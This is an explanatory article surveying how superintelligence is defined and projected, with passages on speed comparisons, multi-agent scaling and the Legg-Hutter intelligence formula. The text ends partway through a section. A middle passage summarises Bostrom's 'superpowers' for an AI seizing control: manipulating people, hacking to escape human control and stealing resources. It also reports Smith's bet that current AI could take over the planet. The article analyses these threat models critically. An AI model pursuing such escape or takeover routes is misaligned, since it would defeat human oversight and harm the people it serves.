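# What superintelligence is projected to be able to do, and the evidence for it

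## What superintelligence means and what it is projected to do

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence that would far exceed people at almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, but philosophers, researchers and the heads of AI companies have described in some detail what it would do, such as complete decades of scientific work in years, persuade or outwit almost anyone, and redesign itself faster than people could follow. These descriptions are projections about a future system rather than measurements of an existing one. How well the available measurements support them depends first on how superintelligence is defined, and definitions differ widely in the level of ability they require.

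### Where authors set the bar

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), an essay by the statistician Irving John Good that later writers usually date to 1965. It opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ..." (as quoted in organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the term now covers any process in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. The definition implies almost directly that the machine could improve on its own design, but not that the improvements would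 come faster and faster. If each better design is harder to find than the last, progress may just as well slow down.

Many later writers quote the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a mind of any kind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field people care about, as quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to augment human thinking. He left open how anyone would build it and whether it would be conscious. He used the term "domain-specific superintelligence" for systems that vastly outperform people in one field and are useless outside it. *AI as IA* gives the examples of Deep Blue, the computer that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi.

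Definitions of superintelligence differ in how far the system must surpass humans. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects rival definitions, one of which puts superintelligence at least as far above the cleverest human as the cleverest human is above a mouse. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a much less demanding definition in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), where the system need only be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both definitions compare the machine with an individual, though most human achievements come from organisations.

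*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Google DeepMind, defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) by comparing it with organisations. An ASI must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology of 2010. It must also work perhaps ten or more times faster, finishing in about a year. It must do both in virtually all domains.

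The date is needed because better tools make people more capable, so a bar defined by human performance would otherwise rise as technology improves. In the extreme case, a large group of experts with modern equipment could build a superintelligence and give it the task, and no machine could ever beat them. Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" bar, at which a large group of people working with the system would do no better than the system alone. They set it aside, partly because it could be misread as meaning that people would have no role. Even if people could add no thinking of their own, they would still be the ones putting the system to use.

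Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more familiar term than superintelligence, but its meaning is even less settled. Here it means AI about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks, as it does for Genewein and colleagues. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building such systems, reserves "full" AGI for a system that works on its own at or beyond expert level in roughly all intellectual tasks. Two forecasters who expect AGI in the same year may therefore expect quite different machines. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, dislikes the term and instead writes of "powerful AI", whose properties he lists in his essay *Machines of Loving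 Grace* (October 2024).

The AI Futures Project has defined some milestones on the way to superintelligence. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the superhuman AI researcher as the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is a broader milestone, at which AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. In November 2026 the forecasters thought the superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A superhuman AI researcher might be bad at law or medicine, so reaching that milestone would not amount to superintelligence under any of the definitions above, but Good's intelligence explosion could start from there.

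These milestones are easy to confuse with uplift, which is how much faster or better people work with AI than without it. Uplift can be large while the work as a whole speeds up only a little, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for the experiment to run. Lifland and colleagues likewise argue that speeding up overall AI progress by some factor is much more significant than raising employees' productivity by that factor.

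### Forms and superpowers

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many minds, none of them necessarily brilliant, that together far outperform any individual or existing organisation. Quality superintelligence thinks better in a way that more time or more minds could not make up for, just as mice could not prove a theorem even if they were faster or more numerous.

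Companies are already a weak form of collective superintelligence, and they can be smarter but slower than their individual members. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of the retailer Target, which was probably much smarter than any individual about setting up procedures and incentives so that someone was ready to respond quickly, although it may have needed months or years to set them up.

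Evidence for one form of superintelligence does not support the others. Fast computer chips are a reason to expect machines that think quickly, and the ease of copying software is a reason to expect many of them, but neither shows that a machine will have better ideas than a person would have given enough time. Amodei's "powerful AI" combines all three forms, with millions of copies, each cleverer than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

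Bostrom also asked which abilities would matter most for an AI trying to take control of the world, and called them superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, summarises the six. Intelligence amplification, the ability to improve its own mind, can supply the others. For example, an AI that is good only at AI research might use that ability to give itself social skills. Strategizing would help it achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. With social manipulation it could win support, steer what people do and talk its way out of human control. Hacking could also help it escape human control, and let it steal money, hardware and infrastructure. Technology research could produce weapons, surveillance and space transport. Economic productivity would earn the money to pay for everything else.

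The list is about abilities useful for seizing power, so it is a poor inventory of what a superintelligence might be good for. Whether an ability counts as a superpower also depends on what other agents nearby can do. An AI that could break into any computer in the world of 2014 would have no hacking superpower if defenders had equally good AI.

### The main projections

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, predicts that AI will have a larger impact than the Industrial Revolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. They give a figure for its speed in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the book's website. By contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025, as Genewein and colleagues summarise it, that AGI may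 turn out to be a "normal technology", with profound effects that are no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and slow enough for societies to adapt.

| Author and date | Projection | Number | Kind of data offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | A machine cleverer than any person designs ever better machines | None | Logical argument |
| Amodei, 2024 | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" speeds up biology and medicine | 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years | History of biological discoveries; personal judgement |
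| MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | AI that can replace human researchers speeds up technology as a whole | 100 years of progress in under 10 | Growth rates of computing and algorithms; an economic model |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superhuman AI changes the world more than the Industrial Revolution did | Within a decade; size not stated | Trend extrapolation, war games, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI, past forecasts |
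| Yudkowsky and Soares, on If Anyone Builds It, 2025 | Machines can think far faster than people | 10,000 times, on existing hardware | Switching speeds of transistors and neurons |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | What AI can do today becomes a cheap commodity | Work that costs $1 billion in computing falls to just under $1,000 in ten years | Trends in hardware and algorithmic efficiency |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | AGI is a "normal technology" | Effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones | Comparison with earlier technologies |

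The figures measure different things. Yudkowsky and Soares compare transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire at most about a hundred times a second. They then allow a thousand transistor operations for each firing, which leaves a factor of 10,000. They present this as what physics permits, without predicting when it would be reached or what the first such system would do. The figure from Genewein and colleagues is still startling, but it is the most modest projection in the table. It doesn't require superintelligence and assumes only that the cost of running a fixed piece of AI work keeps falling fourfold a year.

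Amodei calls his number a guess, but he gives an argument for it. He thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. A few researchers make these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. Amodei concludes that enough extra talent could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold.

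Amodei rejects a hundredfold speedup because experiments take time and some discoveries have to wait for others. He expects a century of progress in biology to include cutting cancer deaths and cases by 95% or more and doubling the human lifespan to 150 years. The weak point in his argument is the choice of examples. CRISPR looks obvious in hindsight, but nobody keeps a list of the ideas that looked just as promising in 1990 and failed after years in the laboratory. He repeated his definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he expected such systems within a year or two. Recent machine discoveries are a first, partial test of his claim.

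Unlike Amodei, who guesses, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate their projection, starting with effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. An algorithm that needs half the computation has the same effect as twice the hardware. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times in computing per dollar, 2.5 times in spending and 3 times in algorithmic efficiency to get 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold rise each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate that effective compute for training grows about tenfold a year. They multiply this by 2.5 for the yearly growth in computers available to run the finished models, and conclude that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human research effort.

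Under MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumptions, making a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to reach roughly 620 times today's level by the end of that decade. Ten times the researchers do not produce ten times the progress, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's work, so effort must immediately rise to about 21.5 times today's level to speed progress up tenfold. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so effort must then grow by 40% a year to hold that pace, which multiplies it by about another 29 over ten years.

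Their conservative scenario far exceeds this. It assumes that once AI has matched human researchers, its research effort grows only fivefold a year. That is still a roughly ten-million-fold increase over a decade, and it yields more than three hundred years of progress. But the result depends heavily on the model. In a footnote, they try a model in which additional researchers gradually run out of work they can do in parallel. The same ten-million-fold increase then gives only a little more than the tenfold speed-up they need, even assuming ideas don't get harder to find, and they concede that "the case no longer seems clear".

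### From capability to effect

The figures for scientific progress all describe effects, meaning changes in the world, whereas a capability is what a system can do when given a task. How quickly capabilities produce effects is limited by bottlenecks, which are steps that more or better thinking cannot speed up. Amodei compares adding intelligence at such a step to hiring more pilots for an air force that has run out of planes. His scientific example is particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and a cleverer physicist would be stuck at the same place.

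Some bottlenecks are rules that people made. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, which was very fast, but Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the American meeting to authorise the Pfizer vaccine came almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Greater intelligence in designing the vaccine would not have shortened that notice period.

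MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment will slow things down, but still expect a century of technological progress in a decade. They argue that with almost unlimited thinking available, scientists could plan each experiment far better and learn more from existing data, and simulations could replace some physical work. They also point out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could make up the total even if medicine stood still. This is a fair defence of their projection, but it also shows how theirs differs from Amodei's projection for medicine, since a century of average progress could arrive without any new cures. Evidence from mathematics, where progress doesn't have to wait for experiments, is therefore weaker evidence about medicine.

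Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the authors most alarmed by superintelligence, accept that greater intelligence may not always translate directly into greater power (*Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on their book's website). But they also point out that groups of people have repeatedly turned fairly small leads in science, technology and planning into dominance over others. Their example in *If Anyone Builds It* is the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the peoples they conquered. Bottlenecks therefore matter more for projections about curing disease than for those about winning a conflict, where being somewhat ahead of the opponent may be enough.

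### Is it already here?

Some writers think AI is already superintelligent. *Superintelligence is already here, today*, an essay in the economist Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, starts from the fact that computers have long been superhuman at memory and calculation. They lacked language, concepts and the ability to recognize loose patterns, which recent AI supplies at roughly human level. A system with both sets of abilities can do things no human can, such as reading a whole scientific literature in minutes and drawing out many of its main conclusions, or being an expert in every subject at once.

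Such systems are "jagged", far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Smith replies that people are jagged too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than humans and rabbits tell sounds apart more finely, yet nobody concludes that humans are not truly intelligent. He suspects that people may already be close to the best possible performance in judgement, intuition and conversation. If he is right, AI may never get much better at these than a thoughtful person.

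Current models are not superintelligent by DeepMind's definition. Genewein and colleagues agree that these models are superhuman in many respects, but their definition requires superhuman ability across virtually all domains. That rules out AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each excels in only one domain. A chatbot that knows every subject is much broader than AlphaFold, but it still doesn't qualify while ordinary people, let alone large groups of experts, do better at many tasks.

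This dispute is partly about what "superintelligence" means and partly about whether the gaps in AI's abilities matter, which depends on the projection. A system that automates research from start to finish has to manage every step, and any step it does badly becomes the bottleneck. But Smith argues that a system could take control of the planet without being the best at everything, as humans did. He bets that today's AI could do it if it had permanent autonomy with long-term memory, capable robots, and a fully automated supply chain for making more AI. Those are large conditions, and his essay offers no test of the bet.

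### Why the tests are indirect

Nobody can run the contest that DeepMind's definition describes, because the machine does not exist and nobody has assembled tens of thousands of experts limited to the technology of 2010. *Keep the Future Human* goes too far when it adds that a system capable of feats beyond any human or group is, by definition, unpredictable by us. A spectator cannot foresee the moves of a chess program that is stronger than any human player, but can quite safely predict that it will win. Similarly, projections about what a superintelligence could achieve can be reasonable even if nobody can say how it would do so.

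Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to reason about superintelligence, which nobody can examine. The first is to extrapolate up from present systems and trends, but a superintelligence may turn out to be very unlike them. The second is to work down from the theoretical limits of any intelligence, which are well understood but may lie far above anything people can build.

Many projections also have consequences that should be visible before superintelligence exists. If progress in biology is limited mostly by a lack of good ideas, as Amodei believes, weaker AI should already be speeding up the parts of science where experiments are cheap. Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view concerns persuasion and forecasting, where researchers can already compare AI's performance with people's. These results can't settle whether a projection is right, because a failing system may just be too weak, and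 progress may stop soon after a success.

Measuring general intelligence above human level with any finite set of tasks is an unsolved problem, according to Genewein and colleagues. When people write the questions and the answer key, a perfect score shows that the machine has reached their level, but not how far beyond it the machine could go.

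## Comparing computers with brains, and people with apes and one another

Since no test measures abilities far above human level, many writers argue by comparison. Some compare computer hardware with brains. Others compare people with chimpanzees, or geniuses with everyone else, to see how much difference a little extra intelligence makes. The measurements are often good, but projecting from any of them requires further assumptions.

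### Clock speed and thinking speed

Modern processors cycle about ten million times as fast as neurons fire. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, according to a passage by Bostrom in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than about 120 metres a second. In wires and optical fibres they travel over a million times faster, at a large fraction of the speed of light.

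Neither ratio means that a computer thinks millions of times faster than a person. In one cycle, a processor might only add a few numbers, while a brain has billions of neurons working at once between one firing and the next. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) points out that the average neuron in the cortex fires only a few times a second. Using this average instead of the peak rate would make the computer's apparent lead dozens of times bigger without making any computer solve a problem sooner.

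Thinking speed depends on how many steps have to happen one after another. A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, and normally has to finish one token before starting the next. Each token may take a trillion operations in a very large model. Chips do many of these at the same time, but not all, because the model processes each token in a series of layers and each layer needs the result of the one before.

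The 10,000-fold speed advantage that Yudkowsky and Soares calculate allows for a thousand steps in sequence each time a neuron fires. They explain on the website of *If Anyone Builds It* that these steps represent only the signal a neuron sends, and not the computation that decides whether it fires. They would be surprised if that computation needed well over a thousand steps in sequence. They also describe a much simpler circuit, in which each neuron is either on or off and fixed wiring determines what happens next. It would run at the full speed of its transistors, but it could not learn and probably could not do what a brain does. Today's models run on general-purpose chips rather than on either kind of circuit, and these chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory.

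A more useful comparison is how much information people and models produce each second. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, reviewed almost a century of measurements and concluded that people produce about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate counts only choices that change the outcome of a task, so pressing a key harder or blinking between keystrokes adds nothing.

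The main example is a fast typist, typing at 120 words a minute, or about 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. People are about as slow when they only have to look. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and one record-holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, so he took in about 12 bits a second. By contrast, the light receptors in one eye can transmit more than a billion bits a second.

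Some researchers dispute the figure of 10 bits a second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) puts speech at about 39 across 17 languages and reading at 28 to 45. Both figures also appear in Zheng and Meister's own table, which ranges from about 5 for memorising binary digits to 50 for recognising objects. But the difference between 10 and 40 hardly matters compared with a ratio of ten million.

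A large commercial model typically writes around 50 tokens a second, though specialised chips have run some smaller models at more than a thousand. Fifty tokens is about 37 words, so the model writes nearly 20 times as fast as the typist. If each letter again counts as one bit, it produces just under 200 bits a second. The difference in reading speed is much greater, because current models can take in several books in seconds and a person needs hours to read one.

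These rates count choices regardless of quality. A typist copying out a physics paper could score higher than the physicist who wrote it. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence even thinks the slowness may have helped. As Genewein and colleagues summarise his argument, people can take in and pass on so little information that they have to build deep internal models of the world and of one another, which a machine with fast input and output may never need. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human text seem to pick up human abstractions, but they aren't sure this is enough.

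### How much computing a brain does

Even if one model thinks only tens of times faster than a person, a data centre can run a great many copies of it. Working out how many human minds those copies amount to requires knowing how much computing a brain does.

The most careful estimate is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. The one he trusts most estimates how many arithmetic operations it would take to model the brain's own mechanisms in enough detail to do what the brain does. He finds answers between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second plausible. Another method starts from a part of the brain whose function machines can already roughly match, such as processing images, and scales up to the whole brain. A third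 derives an upper limit from the brain's energy use and the least energy that computing can require. The fourth, which he discusses only briefly, uses the amount of communication inside the brain.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not enough to match a human brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21. He asks readers not to put much weight on these numbers, and research on the worm *C. elegans* supports that caution. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations.

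If computing power were all that mattered, machines would have matched people some time ago, but nobody had the software. Carlsmith notes that in 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 could perform about 10^14 operations a second, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10^17. A computer also needs enough memory and a fast enough connection to it, which Carlsmith assumes in his estimates.

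Training a machine-learning model takes far more computing than running it once. One image-recognition network needed about 10^19 operations to train but only 10^10 to classify a picture, a billion times fewer. A company that can afford to train a powerful model can therefore run a great many copies of it afterwards.

### How many copies could run at once

The following calculation is only an illustration, and its round numbers describe no particular data centre or model. Suppose a data centre can perform 10^21 operations a second, and the model needs 10^12 operations for each token:

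- 10^21 operations a second ÷ 10^12 operations per token = 10^9 tokens a second
- 10^9 tokens a second ÷ 50 tokens a second for each copy = 20 million copies
- at 10% utilisation, because chips often wait for data = 2 million copies

Two million copies of the model working day and night would write as much as nearly 160 million fast typists working a 40-hour week. Each copy uses 5 × 10^13 operations a second, which is near the bottom of the range that Carlsmith finds plausible for a brain. Using that much computation doesn't show that the model can do what a brain does, just as Fugaku's speed didn't enable it to think.

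The data centre's capacity is much less certain when measured in brains instead of tokens. Using Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations a second per brain, the same data centre at full utilisation could run the equivalent of a million brains. His plausible range gives 10,000 to 100 million brains, and if a brain takes 10^21 operations a second, the data centre could run only one. If effective compute grows tenfold a year for a decade, as Genewein and colleagues suppose, each copy running today could become 10 billion, which is more than the number of people alive.

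Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, including being easy to copy. They chose advantages that grow as computers improve, so the gap between people and machines should widen.

| Advantage | What a digital system can do | How people compare |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Take in several books in seconds | Hours for one book |
| Internal processing speed | Use more computing power to take steps faster or do more of them at once | Neurons work at a fixed pace |
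| Memory | Memorise large parts of the internet | Only a few things in mind at once |
| Independence from hardware | Move to a better computer, perhaps while running | Each mind stays in its own brain |
| Perfect copying | Duplicate a system along with everything it has learned | Each child starts again |
| Sharing of experience | Pool what many copies learn, sometimes directly as changes to the model | Speech and writing, at tens of bits a second |

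Only the first two concern speed. Copying and sharing matter most for collective superintelligence, and a larger memory might improve the quality of thinking. But Genewein and colleagues note that sharing experience has limits, because a record of what another system did may not be enough to learn how to make decisions, much as a child doesn't learn to ride a bicycle by watching someone else.

### Do more agents achieve more?

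Whether a million copies would be worth much more than one depends on how well they work together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams of them. Each agent was a language model that took an action, saw the result and then decided what to do next. The study tested 260 configurations on six sets of tasks, which included web research, financial analysis, software repair and planning in a game. In some teams the agents worked separately and pooled their answers, while in others they talked to each other, reported to a coordinator or did both. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

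The results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, where the work splits easily into parts, teams with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. In the planning game, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent, because each step depended on the ones before. On web tasks, agents that talked to each other scored 9.2% higher.

Teams of agents struggle partly because their members have to condense what they know into messages, which loses some of it, while a single agent has a record of everything it has done. Dividing a fixed budget also leaves each agent with less for using complicated tools. Teams amplified errors 17.2 times when their members worked separately, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work. On simpler tests, such as writing a short program in one go, teams do better because the agents can outvote a mistake.

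Adding agents also tended to make results worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Better models will pass that threshold on more tasks, but people would presumably also give them harder tasks, on which a single agent would again fail more often than not. The threshold is therefore more useful for deciding which tasks to split among agents than for predicting how much a team of better models could achieve.

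The experiment provides limited evidence about a data centre full of copies, because Kim and colleagues kept the budget fixed as teams grew, whereas each extra copy in a data centre brings its own computing power. Their statistical model also explains only about 37% of the variation in scores, although it identified the best arrangement for 87% of the held-out configurations.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several other experiments in which the gains from adding agents levelled off or reversed. It attributes this to agents duplicating each other's output, differing too little from one another and spending more and more effort on coordination. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, which argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later.

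The lack of variety may be a bigger problem for machines than it was for people, because a million copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots. Human groups gain from working in parallel and from having members who know different things. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how much identical models can gain from differences in knowledge. The "specialists" in today's AI teams are often the same model with different instructions.

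People communicate so slowly that large organisations need many layers of managers, and information gets lost at each one. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. This is a good reason to think AI organisations could grow larger than human ones before becoming unmanageable, but the AI teams tested so far have also lost information in their messages.

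### From apes to Einstein

Hardware comparisons give little evidence about whether a machine could think better than people. The comparison with apes addresses that question. In his short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which shares its title with his later book, Bostrom argues that people owe their dominance to their brains, since they have no special strength and no unusually sharp teeth. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, he adds that fairly minor changes in brain size and wiring separate people from other apes. The changes possible in machines are far larger, so he expects their consequences to be larger too.

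A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky put the figure at four in 2013 and drew two conclusions from it. Kaj Sotala repeats them in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), a paper on how far and how fast AI could surpass people. The first is that size alone can't explain why humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees. Evolution can change brain size quickly, so if size were enough, the step from ape to human should have taken much less time. The way the brain works must have improved as well. The second is that steady gains in intelligence do not always require exponentially more hardware, since a fourfold increase was enough here.

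In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only roughly linear improvement at tasks such as playing chess and forecasting the weather. If intelligence behaves the same way, each further gain will require more computing power than the last. He also objects that a claim as strong as an intelligence explosion needs much better evidence than its supporters have offered.

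Both arguments lack a unit of intelligence that covers chimpanzees, people and machines, and "linear" means little without one. Chess ratings rise by a fixed number of points each time a player's odds of beating a given opponent grow by a fixed proportion, so progress that looks linear in rating points could look exponential on another scale. Thorstad at least has many measurements over several decades, whereas the argument from apes rests on one case, and the human brain changed in many other ways as it grew.

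Yudkowsky's best-known comparison, from his essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), is between a village idiot and Einstein. He argued that the gap between them looks enormous to people but is tiny on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, because all humans have nearly the same brain design. If he is right, an AI that improves steadily could seem stupid for years and then pass quickly from below the human average to beyond any genius.

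Data on human ability can't confirm that the gap is tiny, but they show that differences in ability among very able people go with large differences in achievement. Sotala uses the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented Americans identified between 1972 and 1997.

| Group | Earned a doctorate | Tenure at a top-50 US university | Earned a patent |
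|---|---|---|---|
| General population | about 1% | not given | 1% |
| Lowest quarter of the top 1% in ability | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Highest quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | not given | not given | 19% |

Sotala takes these figures as evidence that extra intelligence keeps improving people's achievements throughout the human range. The figures are consistent with that and show no sign of a ceiling. But some of these rewards depend on rank. A top university has a limited number of posts, so a candidate who is slightly better than the rest may get one without being seven times as good a researcher. Patents are less scarce, and the highest quarter is only about twice as successful at getting them as the lowest. Able children may also have had richer parents or better schools. Even in the most gifted group, four out of five people had no patent.

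Sotala has a better argument against a ceiling. Human intelligence is limited by things unrelated to how useful more of it would be. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Brains use a lot of energy, nerve signals are slow, and the more neurons a brain has, the more of its volume goes to the wiring between them. It would be a strange coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful exactly at these limits.

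### What expertise depends on

Sotala devotes much of his paper to what experts need besides intelligence. Through long practice, they learn which features of a situation matter, so they rarely weigh every option. A firefighter, for example, can often tell at a glance what kind of fire it is and what to do. When a situation is unfamiliar, experts run through it in their heads.

People improve with practice only if they get good feedback. The psychologist James Shanteau divided professions into those whose experienced members perform well, such as chess masters, test pilots and weather forecasters, and those whose experienced members don't, such as stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon finds out whether the forecast was right, while an intelligence analyst may never find out. However quickly it could think, a superintelligence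 would have the same problem with questions where it never found out whether its answers were right.

Sotala still sees a lot of room between the best human performance and the best possible. Research by the psychologist Gary Klein suggests that people can handle only about three causes and six steps when they play out a situation in their heads. One professor used three factors, inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange, to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. Less expert people could name only two of these factors and had no working model. Sotala infers that even a few more factors could improve predictions considerably, and computer models can already include thousands.

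The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The professor may have succeeded because he chose the right three factors, and a program that tracks thousands of the wrong ones would do no better. Sotala also cites "superforecasters", amateurs in a forecasting tournament who predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants did at 100 days. He says himself that they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others. This suggests that people can improve a good deal through method and effort, with the brains they have.

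Sotala also expects machines to learn much faster than people. Versions of AlphaGo trained for perhaps a year in total before beating Lee Sedol, who had been a professional Go player since 1995, and Sotala describes a twenty-fold advantage in learning speed. But this advantage is in elapsed time. According to Carlsmith, a later version, AlphaGo Zero, played about five million games against itself, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. It learned quickly because it could play quickly, but it needed far more experience than any human champion gets. Machines can't gain experience this quickly from drug trials, which take much longer to run than a simulated game of Go.

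Sotala thinks a machine could learn a lot from what people have already written, since many subjects don't require new experiments. Chess players, for example, spend more time studying published games than playing opponents. He concludes that AI could plausibly go from unremarkable to dominant within days or weeks, because he found no good lower limit on how long this would take. The lack of a limit leaves the possibility open but doesn't make it likely.

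### Brains or culture?

The argument from apes depends on the claim that people's achievements come from their brains. But human brains have been about their present size for well over 100,000 years, and people lived by hunting and gathering for nearly all of that time, so brains can't explain why the last few centuries were so different.

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people's real advantage is culture, the knowledge and tools that each generation inherits and adds to. When researchers gave chimpanzees and two-year-old children the same tests, the children did about as well as the chimpanzees on space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from others. Even educated adults can fail to survive without the right inherited knowledge. The explorers Burke and Wills starved in 1861 at Cooper Creek in Australia, where Aboriginal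 people knew how to find and prepare enough food.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a similar argument against projections of superintelligence. In their view, what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and people have gained it through technology while their biology has stayed almost the same. Since AI is part of that technology, machines would have to outperform people equipped with AI, who are much harder to beat than people without it.

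Henrich's argument is convincing about the past. A brilliant machine with no access to tools or human knowledge would probably achieve about as much as a brilliant person alone in a desert, but no company is building such a machine. Language models are trained on an enormous share of what people have written, so they start with much of human culture. They may still lack the parts that nobody writes down, such as the skill of a good laboratory technician.

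Machines could also add to culture faster than people do. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the recent growth in human abilities to accumulated knowledge and the division of labour, because genes change slowly. They say Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food, even with every earlier physics book to hand. AI systems can exchange knowledge much faster than people, and one generation's results can be used directly to train the next. A possible obstacle is that today's models learn mostly from human concepts and may be poor at forming new ones, which scientific progress has often needed.

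If culture matters as much as Henrich believes, the size of a chimpanzee's brain is weak evidence of what AI could do. The experiments with teams of agents are more relevant, because culture grows only when many minds pass on what they learn and correct one another's mistakes. Kim and colleagues' agents did this well enough to gain a lot in financial analysis, but they would have done better alone in the planning game.

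## Limits set by physics, computation and missing information

Comparisons with brains, apes and geniuses give little idea of how much more capable than people a mind could be. Theorists have approached that question by describing the best agent that is mathematically possible. Physics, computational difficulty and missing data limit what any real system can do, however intelligent it is.

### The best possible agent

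*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gives a formula for it. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds with observations and a reward. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the rounds, while guessing at random wins a third. A good agent notices if the coins are biased and changes its guess.

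An agent's score combines its results in every possible environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
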